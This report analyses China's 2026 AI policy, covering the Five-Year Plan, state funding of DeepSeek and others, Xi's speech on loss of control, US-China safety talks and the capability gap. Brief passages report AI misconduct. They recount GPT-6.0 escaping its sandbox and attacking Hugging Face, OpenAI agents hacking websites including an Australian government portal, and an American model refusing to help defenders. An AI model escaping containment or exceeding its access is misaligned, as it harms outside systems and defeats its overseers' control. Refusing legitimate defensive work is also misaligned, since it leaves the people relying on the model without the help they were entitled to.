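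Chorzempa thinks the plan resembles the Trump administration's, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. He quotes the Chinese plan on winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". But in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, this phrase comes at the end of a general survey of China's situation, not a passage specifically about AI. The survey also covers protectionism, weak demand and an ageing population.

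The Five-Year Plan uses its most urgent language for chips and other industrial bottlenecks. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next list, which covers frontier technologies and also includes quantum computers, nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration. The wording there is calmer, and the first task under AI is to develop high-performance AI chips.

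The chapter on computing power is partly about getting more out of a limited supply. Officials are to monitor and schedule compute across the country, encourage leasing and reduce costs for small companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the export controls were pushing Beijing towards efficiency. She cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. In her view the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can stop local governments from building unneeded data centres.

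The plan promises only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. American data centres were already reaching gigawatt scale, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, as Chan told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026). Chinese companies could still build such clusters without waiting for the government, but a state that wanted to reach AGI first would probably have moved past feasibility studies.

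AI+ gets the most space. The plan repeats the programme announced the previous August and lists projects in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, from crop breeding to AI tutors. It also calls for China to seize the "commanding heights", as American Affairs translates the phrase, of AI's industrial applications, which a country could hold even if its best model trailed the best American one.

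### The phrase about general AI

The Five-Year Plan promises support for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a passage on model research that first mentions agents, robots and swarm intelligence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Politburo had used the same Chinese term in April 2023, but only in a meeting summary, so including it in a Five-Year Plan gave it more official weight.

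Johanna Costigan, an independent writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the plan's mention of AGI is modest. She argues that "exploring pathways" describes a long-term goal, and points out that the one-year Government Work Report left AGI out. Her reading depends partly on translating the term as "general-purpose" AI, a translation other specialists dispute. Even if the drafters meant human-level AI, they set no deadline, budget or test for it.

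Costigan says the phrase is as close as the plan gets to AGI, but the brain-research projects listed in EUCLERA's version include one to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is somewhat closer, because "build" is a stronger verb than "explore" and an intelligence modelled on the brain sounds more like AGI than a versatile chatbot does. Still, the project is listed alongside work on brain diseases and neural sensors, far from the passages on language models. Its inclusion suggests that officials were continuing to back several approaches to general intelligence.

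Trivium China and Costigan can both be right because they are answering different questions. The mention of AGI is new and gives officials and companies permission to work on it, but does not require them to hurry. Costigan thinks companies took it to mean that they could discuss AGI, but that it should not become China's only approach to AI.

### Where the 184 billion dollars comes from

People who argue that China is spending heavily on AI often cite an estimate that state-guided funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey of AI, uses the estimate to warn that private investment figures understate China's total investment in AI.

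The estimate comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which studied 1,863 government venture capital funds. These funds invest public money in companies in return for shares. Most of the money passes through other funds first, so the paper traced it through up to four layers of ownership to companies that made something. It found that the money had reached 9,623 AI firms.

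Their definition of an AI firm is very broad. They searched the registered business descriptions of all Chinese companies for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", and counted 1.4 million AI firms. A maker of factory equipment could qualify, and so could a facial-recognition company that sells to the police. The data on the funds also stop in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, so very little of the $184 billion can have paid for China's response to it.

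Government funds put 23 percent of their money into AI firms, only slightly more than the 21 percent that private funds did. The government funds were spread more evenly across the country, were relatively strong in poorer provinces, and backed companies with weaker records. By the time of the investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced on average three times as much software. The companies the government backed went on to increase their software output by around 500 percent, so its choices were not simply wasteful. But the pattern of investment looks more like regional development than an attempt to build the world's most powerful AI.

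### How the sums compare with American investment

American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, while Chinese private investors put in $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The American government invested much less than American private investors, with about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over twelve years, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

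| Source of money | Period | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government funds, to AI firms broadly defined | 2000 to 2023 | 184 |
| US government, AI contracts and grants | 2013 to 2024 | 20.4 |
| Chinese private investment in AI | 2025 | 12.4 |
| US private investment in AI | 2025 | 285.9 |
| Alibaba, planned AI investment | Three years | Over 53 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned spending | 2026 | 650 |

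The last two rows come from Chan's testimony. They partly explain why the private investment figures are so lopsided, because a large company's spending on its own data centres does not count as investment in an AI firm.

The state funds' AI investment began to grow steadily in 2015. If all $184 billion had arrived since then, it would average about $22 billion a year. Even with that added to China's private investment in 2025, American private investors would still have invested about eight times as much. This rough calculation mixes different years and definitions, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

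Beijing has since announced more money, including a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or more than $8 billion. American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own money to get national capital. Chan describes a new $138 billion venture fund with robots and other physical forms of AI as a key target. These announcements overlap, cover many technologies and will take years to turn into spending.

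The state has also become more important because other investors have pulled back. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Total investment in Chinese AI deals peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021 and then fell to $10 billion or $11 billion a year. So at least some of the state money probably replaced private and foreign money instead of adding to it.

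### DeepSeek's state shareholders

In May 2026 the government seemed about to become DeepSeek's main outside backer. Lazarus reported that the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, was leading the company's first outside funding round. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported instead that DeepSeek was negotiating with the national AI fund, whose primary backer is the Big Fund.

The state contributed little of the money. DeepSeek raised roughly 51 billion yuan, of which the national AI fund put in 1 billion, a tenth as much as Tencent. Company records reported by the financial site East Money in July show that the AI fund owns about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, and the Big Fund's indirect stake is smaller still. The AI fund doesn't seem to have received a special price. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that a fund backed by a luggage maker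 paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.83 percent, almost the same price per share.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated that remarks attributed to him about competition with the United States had spread online. By the end of October, the round had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied 27 percent of this, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to figures from The Information cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-owned securities firms, which each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund added only another 1 billion.

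The new investment valued DeepSeek at 615.5 billion yuan, so the state investors' 28 billion or so bought them less than 5 percent of the company. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that most outside investors have no vote, but the national fund does. That gives the government a formal say that Tencent apparently did not get with its much larger investment. The fund's vote can't override Liang, who keeps control through the partnerships that hold the investors' shares.

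According to 世界新聞網, the industrial companies among these investors mainly wanted to use DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses and the financial ones mainly wanted returns, though many also hoped to support Chinese models. Fan and Li report that Liang pledged to investors to keep pursuing AGI and releasing open models, and that DeepSeek's managers put research ahead of short-term revenue. All the investors could therefore have known that they were funding an attempt to build AGI. Chinese state-owned companies are now helping to pay for that attempt, even if few of them invested for that reason.

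Some of the money may also go to Nvidia, an American company. The Information reports that DeepSeek doubled its target partway through fundraising because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

### How subsidies steer companies without orders

Most Chinese AI companies will never receive an investment on this scale, but local governments help many of them with computing costs. Cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the price of renting compute. According to American Affairs, a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and the largest in Hangzhou is worth $1.1 million.

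This is useful to a start-up but does little for a company at the frontier. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour when it calculated the cost of V3. At that price, $200,000 rents a chip for 100,000 hours, less than 4 percent of the chip time used to train V3. Even the largest Hangzhou voucher would cover only about a fifth of that training. Some companies get more. A New York Times report, as summarised by the Greek site enikos.gr, describes a technology park near Beijing where the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

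Officials use subsidies to encourage Chinese-made compute, open-source models and industrial uses of AI. Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's compute bill if the compute is Chinese-made and 30 percent if it is foreign, so companies can still choose Nvidia but get less back. Hangzhou gives 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source and 5 million yuan for products with uses in manufacturing and heavy industry.

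Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management said in the DigiChina forum that the Ministry of Finance had also proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government purchases. A Chinese bid of 115 yuan would be treated as 92 and chosen over a foreign bid of 100. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have also reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half, which helps make up for the chips' weaknesses.

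Sun argues that companies respond to these incentives before anyone requires them to. Zhipu adapted its GLM models to chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because public-sector customers had in practice come to expect it. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. The domestic option had become more profitable, so neither company needed an order from Beijing or a belief in national rivalry to choose it. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects.

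The government can help companies raise money without spending its own. The Five-Year Plan promises to support technology companies in issuing bonds or listing on a stock exchange. Paul Triolo told DigiChina that some large banks were aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies. Zhipu, MiniMax and several chip designers listed in Shanghai or Hong Kong around the start of 2026. DeepSeek has hired a state-owned securities firm to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology board.

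Sun also points out a weakness in this system. If officials subsidise the wrong technology, companies will adopt it. A company that chooses a Chinese chip because subsidies make it cheap may train its models more slowly, and the subsidies do not make up for the lost time.

### Manus and the limits on companies' freedom

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, agreed in 2025 to sell itself to Meta, the owner of Facebook, for $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale. The deal alarmed officials enough that they restricted other companies too. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission told Moonshot, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun not to accept American capital without its explicit approval.

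Officials were willing to let market incentives decide which chips a company bought or whether it published its models, but not who owned it. They treated a successful AI company as a national asset that its founders could not freely sell to an American buyer.

This could be a move in a race, since it kept a Chinese team from working for one of China's main competitors. But it also hindered anyone in a hurry. Moonshot was trying to raise $1 billion at the time, and the new rule made one of the world's largest pools of capital harder to reach. The immediate loss may have been small, because in January 2025 Washington had already banned American investors from backing Chinese AI companies. Over time, founders who can't sell their companies to foreigners may find it harder to attract investors, and will depend more on Chinese money, including the state's.

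### Which aim the spending fits

The state's spending best fits the goal of self-reliance. On a visit to the technology park near Beijing in February, Xi said that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. It has done this most clearly with chips. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like" and reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. The higher rebates for domestic compute and the rule on American capital also serve self-reliance, even where they slow a company down.

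The government's second goal is diffusion, which means getting thousands of companies to use AI. This explains why Hangzhou pays more for a factory application than for an open model, and why the Five-Year Plan has pages on AI+ but half a sentence on general AI. Local vouchers are too small and scattered to produce a frontier model, but they suit this goal.

A race to AGI is the weakest explanation for the state's spending, although some of what the state is buying, especially chip factories, would be useful in such a race later. American Affairs argues that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach, which would explain why it invests a little in general AI and much more elsewhere.

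DeepSeek's second funding round is the main reason for doubt, because it put far more state money behind a company that openly wants AGI. But the state was following the company's success, investing only after Liang's hedge fund had paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous. By contrast, Beraja and colleagues found that the government had invested first in about 71 percent of the firms that took both state and private investment.

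## April to November 2026: Chinese fears about powerful models and the talks with Washington

### How Claude Mythos looked from China

The Five-Year Plan presented more capable AI as desirable for China. In April 2026, a month after the plan was adopted, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software. Some Chinese officials likened the model to a nuclear weapon.

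The comparison overstated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but less clear evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. Chinese officials still had reason to worry. Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in China, so Chinese banks and power companies had little hope of getting early access. Beijing also could not rule out that American agencies would use the model against Chinese networks.

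The nuclear comparison can support two opposite policies. Countries often try to build a weapon that a rival already has, as China did in the 1950s and 1960s. But governments also try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and they set up hotlines to prevent accidents. An official who took the comparison seriously could want China to build its own Mythos quickly and also want to stop anyone from publishing one.

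The case for catching up is in one way stronger for hacking models than for bombs, because a model that can find a way into a computer system can also show the owner what to repair. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, recounts that OpenAI's GPT-6.0 escaped that summer from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Kristy Loke adds in the same collection that an American proprietary model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. A Chinese official could easily conclude that a country needs capable models of its own in case foreign ones refuse to help.

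The case for caution is also stronger in China than in the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Criminals and foreign governments could download an open-weight Chinese equivalent of Mythos on the day of its release, and nobody could withdraw it. China could avoid this by keeping such a model closed, so the two policies conflict more over releasing models than over training them.

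A government can want or fear a model that finds software flaws without having a view on whether AGI will arrive.

### Warnings from Chinese experts

In June, leading Chinese experts talked to the American magazine WIRED about a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station spread radioactive material across Europe and turned many people against nuclear power. The phrase usually means an AI accident so serious that governments can no longer ignore the danger.

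An accident like Chernobyl would be a different danger from the one the officials saw in Mythos. A nuclear weapon threatens other countries, but the Chernobyl reactor harmed the country that ran it as well as its neighbours. Having better models than the United States would not protect China from such an accident, whichever country caused it. A disaster could also set the AI industry back by years, so even officials who care mainly about economic growth have a reason to prevent one.

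Some senior Chinese scientists had been giving such warnings for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Zeng and Yao both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes.

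MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and it compiled these statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. A collection of Chinese calls for faster development could probably be just as long. The statements show that people with access to the government take extreme risks seriously. But most of the statements call for rules and cooperation, which a government can support while still trying to catch up.

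### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July, Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in the conference's nine-year history. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, told DigiChina that Xi's fullest remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo study sessions, which outsiders know only from summaries.

Early in the speech, Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines. Arcesati thinks his answer reflects a vision that Chinese leaders have developed over a decade, in which people work closely with machines and stay in charge. Officials have long said that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*), but they may mean that it should obey the Party, resist hackers or run on Chinese technology. In Shanghai, Xi also spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*), which more naturally describes an AI system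 that people can no longer direct or stop. According to the official English text that MIRI quotes, he said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Arcesati knows of no earlier time when Xi mentioned this risk for AI specifically. Xi had raised a similar alarm in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Much of this repeated what he had told the Politburo in April 2025. More importantly, this time he named the danger, and he did so in public, where ministries, companies and foreign governments would hear it.

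He also distinguished between two kinds of risk, which Arcesati translates as "inherent" and "secondary". She thinks the first may refer to flaws in the design of models. Loke prefers "internal" and "external", and sees an overlap with the Western distinction between AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and AI that people misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by the prominence Xi gave AI safety. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly alongside other topics. Xi had also discussed AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier.

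Xi wanted AI kept under control, but he did not present safety as a reason to slow down. In a passage that the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian quotes in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), he compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". China's ambassador to the United Nations had used a similar image in 2023, but as a warning. He said that AI could become a runaway wild horse and that people must be able to press a stop button.

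The speech also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China considers this notable because Chinese companies had growing reasons to close their models. Larger models cost more to train, so companies need to earn more from them, and more powerful models are more dangerous to publish. But she thinks the popularity of Chinese models abroad gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while cheap open American models are scarce.

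Loke argues more broadly that Xi made openness central to his whole vision for AI, and that Beijing thereby rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. This is plausible, but a country that is behind gives up less by being open than the leader does, because the leader already has better models. Xi's support for openness in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what China would do if its models were ahead.

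### Concern, diplomacy or political control

Triolo takes Xi's warning as a sign of real concern and calls it groundbreaking. A leading AI safety researcher joked to him in Shanghai that the passages on safety "could have been written by me". Lu thinks the concern grew as Chinese models improved. While Chinese models trailed far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most powerful models as somebody else's problem and regulate only how companies used AI. This was harder by July, particularly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference.

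Lu also sees a diplomatic motive, because a country that wants to lead the world on AI has to engage with other countries' worries. On 16 July, the day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The members reportedly include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

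Johanna Costigan thinks these countries were the intended audience when Xi said AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations. She doubts Beijing would apply the principle consistently, for example to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology were not very successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most.

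Diplomacy explains the training places better than it explains Xi's warning about loss of control. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva earlier in July, and Graylin and colleagues report that governments there prioritized building their own AI capacity. Most of the non-government groups ranked safety first. If Xi had wanted only to please the governments of developing countries, he could have talked about training and cheap models and left out the warning.

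The third interpretation is that Xi was preparing to tighten political control. The day before the speech, the Party's main theoretical journal published an essay that, according to Arcesati, leans towards a broad definition of human control. That definition covers preserving human judgement and power in general, whereas Western debates focus on the danger from superintelligence. She is waiting to see whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry.

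Graylin's contacts close to the regulators gave some support to this more sceptical view, saying that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that regulators worried mainly about politically sensitive content, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Triolo visited the same conference and came away more impressed, but he spent much of his time with safety researchers, who are most likely to share Xi's stated concern.

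Xi may well have had all three motives. A system that lets officials stop a dangerous model would also let them stop one that gives unwelcome political answers, and either use would sound responsible abroad. The best evidence of which motive matters most will be the tests that regulators require companies to run. Compulsory tests for hacking, help with biological weapons and escape from human control would suggest real concern about dangerous models, while more tests of political content would suggest that little had changed.

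### Safety tests and limits on release

By August, China's safety measures were mostly proposals to other countries and new work by research institutes. The Cyberspace Administration published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents around the time of the conference, and the National Development and Reform Commission published a plan for international cooperation. Lu described the domestic requirements for foundation models as modest. Schaefer expected tighter regulation soon, with more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

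China does have people who can do the testing. Triolo describes a division of labour between Shanghai and Beijing. In Shanghai, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, told the conference how it would check a model's abilities, safety and use of tools throughout development. In Beijing, researchers at Tsinghua work on international standards, and Zeng Yi's institute has built a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench as part of its work on severe risks, including catastrophic ones.

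The Shanghai laboratory also builds its own models. This gives it skills that an outside inspector would lack, but creates a conflict of interest because it would be judging its competitors. Its apparent lack of authority is a bigger weakness. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. China could therefore have tested a model like Mythos in the summer of 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone was responsible for doing so.

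The most drastic measure under discussion would limit the release of Chinese models. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July that officials had met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including some that the companies had not yet released. The authorities were also considering tighter export controls on chip technology.

Arcesati says it is unclear whether officials were worried about dangerous models or about giving away Chinese know-how. The details of a rule would help to settle this. Officials who feared the models would also restrict who could use them inside China, while officials who wanted to protect know-how would restrict only foreigners. But for open-weight models, the two policies would have much the same effect. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can pass them on, so even a rule aimed only at foreigners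 would force companies to stop publishing the models it covered.

Such a rule would be expensive, because demand from abroad had become the labs' main source of growth, as Graylin found. It would also be hard to reconcile with Xi's public support for openness. Loke thinks a blanket ban is unlikely because regulators have tended since 2023 to forbid specific harms while leaving companies room to experiment. She expects them to handle open models similarly, with different rules for different levels of risk.

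### The agreement of September

The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese state television reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it in New York.

Both men are responsible for the economy rather than for technology or defence. They already met regularly, so talks were easier to start, but their role also tied AI to a dispute about tariffs. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that in November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on China.

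Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced two agreements on AI. The countries would hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

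The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence". The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, therefore refers to AI in general, not specifically to machines far more capable than people.

A more serious gap is that the governments did not say which events would count as an "incident" and justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives an example of when the channel might be needed. OpenAI had admitted that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how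 Washington would convince Beijing that a similar intrusion into Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

China seems to have had three aims for the November round of talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking with people close to the Chinese negotiating team. The first was a shared way of grading risks, including a definition of serious loss of control. The second was a set of rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. The third was a larger part for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance.

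These aims are surprising given what Graylin had heard in Shanghai. He had predicted that proposals about loss of control would make no progress with Chinese officials, and that the two countries would find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. But by late September, an account close to the state was listing runaway and escaping models among the first things to discuss.

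The change may reflect growing concern, but a duty to report would also have benefited China. The best-known escapes had involved an American company's systems, so the United States would at first have done most of the reporting, and Chinese officials would have learned more about the failures of the world's most advanced models.

Chinese scholars had suggested similar limits to cooperation. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommends working together on dangers that cross borders and can be addressed without either side revealing its most sensitive technology. Cai's proposals include common methods for testing models, notification of serious accidents and human control of nuclear weapons. Cai considers cooperation on advanced chips, training data and the core abilities of models unlikely soon.

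The Foreign Ministry also made clear that China did not want to settle the rules for AI with the United States alone. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an important pathway for governing AI but said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

### The military agreement in Shenzhen

American officials gave different impressions of the talks before the next summit. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries had launched a new dialogue and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical conversations but that he had nothing to announce, as IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*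 (2026) reports. Both statements could be true, since a dialogue can begin before it produces results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

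The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment.

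Bessent's words could support two very different rules. In the interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. The first rule would apply to every target a drone selects, while the second would let a commander approve an operation in the morning and leave machines to choose the targets for the rest of the day.

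Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because an inspector who examines a weapon afterwards may not be able to tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have been trying to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. Waiting for a person would remove part of that advantage. Liao also fears that commanders under pressure will accept whatever the machine recommends, leaving a person involved but not in control.

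If the Chinese side did agree, the Shenzhen pledge goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the 2024 pledge is firmer, because both governments made it public.

### Whether the dialogue has met

If the Chinese account of the trade talks in New York is correct, the two governments have already held at least one round of the dialogue. Some reports call the November round the first, probably because the two presidents did not formally establish the dialogue until 25 September. But both governments called the November meeting the "next" one, which fits the Chinese account.

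It is less clear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as due that month. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* and said officials had been settling the agenda and participant list, partly online. By 5 December there was no public report that it had happened. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed the meeting until Xi's expected trip to Miami later in December for a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

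A short delay would not mean the talks had failed. It would matter more if the incident channel were also unfinished, because neither government has said publicly who would answer a call or what would count as an emergency.

### What neither government has agreed to slow

Nothing the two governments have announced would slow AI development. They have not agreed to delay a model, limit companies' training compute, or keep dangerous models closed. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump felt free to approve talks because Trump was confident the United States was ahead. This suggests that the talks could become harder if China catches up.

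Trump had ruled out a slowdown before the September summit. Weeks after telling American companies not to slow down, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During the visit, Xi spoke publicly about keeping AI under human control. His tone differed from Trump's, but he did not ask for slower development either.

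The competition over chips continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the effort to stay ahead.

Early in December, several of the Chinese government's best-known advisers said they opposed slowing AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had each published an essay on 30 November calling for more caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports how Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong that week. Gao Wen, who sits on the national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He wanted to restrict only systems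 that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and the market should determine the pace of AI development, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must meet safety standards and report accidents but can still develop new aircraft. His suspicion of the American executives is understandable, because the American companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down equally.

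Xue Lan of Tsinghua, another leader of the Chinese AI safety association, moderated the discussion. He said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, and he recommended paying constant attention to how models behave while development continues. Many Americans who also believe that AI is helping to improve itself conclude instead that their country must either win the race or find a way to stop.

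## How much the will to catch up sets the pace of Chinese frontier models

### The gap in December 2026

When Gao Wen and other advisers rejected a slowdown in December 2026, the best public Chinese models still trailed the best American ones by roughly six to nine months. Analysts' estimates of the gap during the year ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months, and much of the disagreement came from how they measured it.

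Some estimates measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds when American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, does something similar with its own set of tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compared open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones.

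Others compare scores or ranks. Bloomberg Intelligence used a single benchmark, LiveBench, to measure the 3 percent gap reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford's annual AI Index used Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, to measure the 2.7 percent gap reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on its own index.

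| Who measured | When | Chinese models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford, from Arena votes | March 2026 | The best on Arena | 2.7 percent behind |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind |
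| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Third in the world |
| Artificial Analysis | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Ninth in the world |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, from LiveBench | September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 percent behind |
| Artificial Analysis | Late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 |

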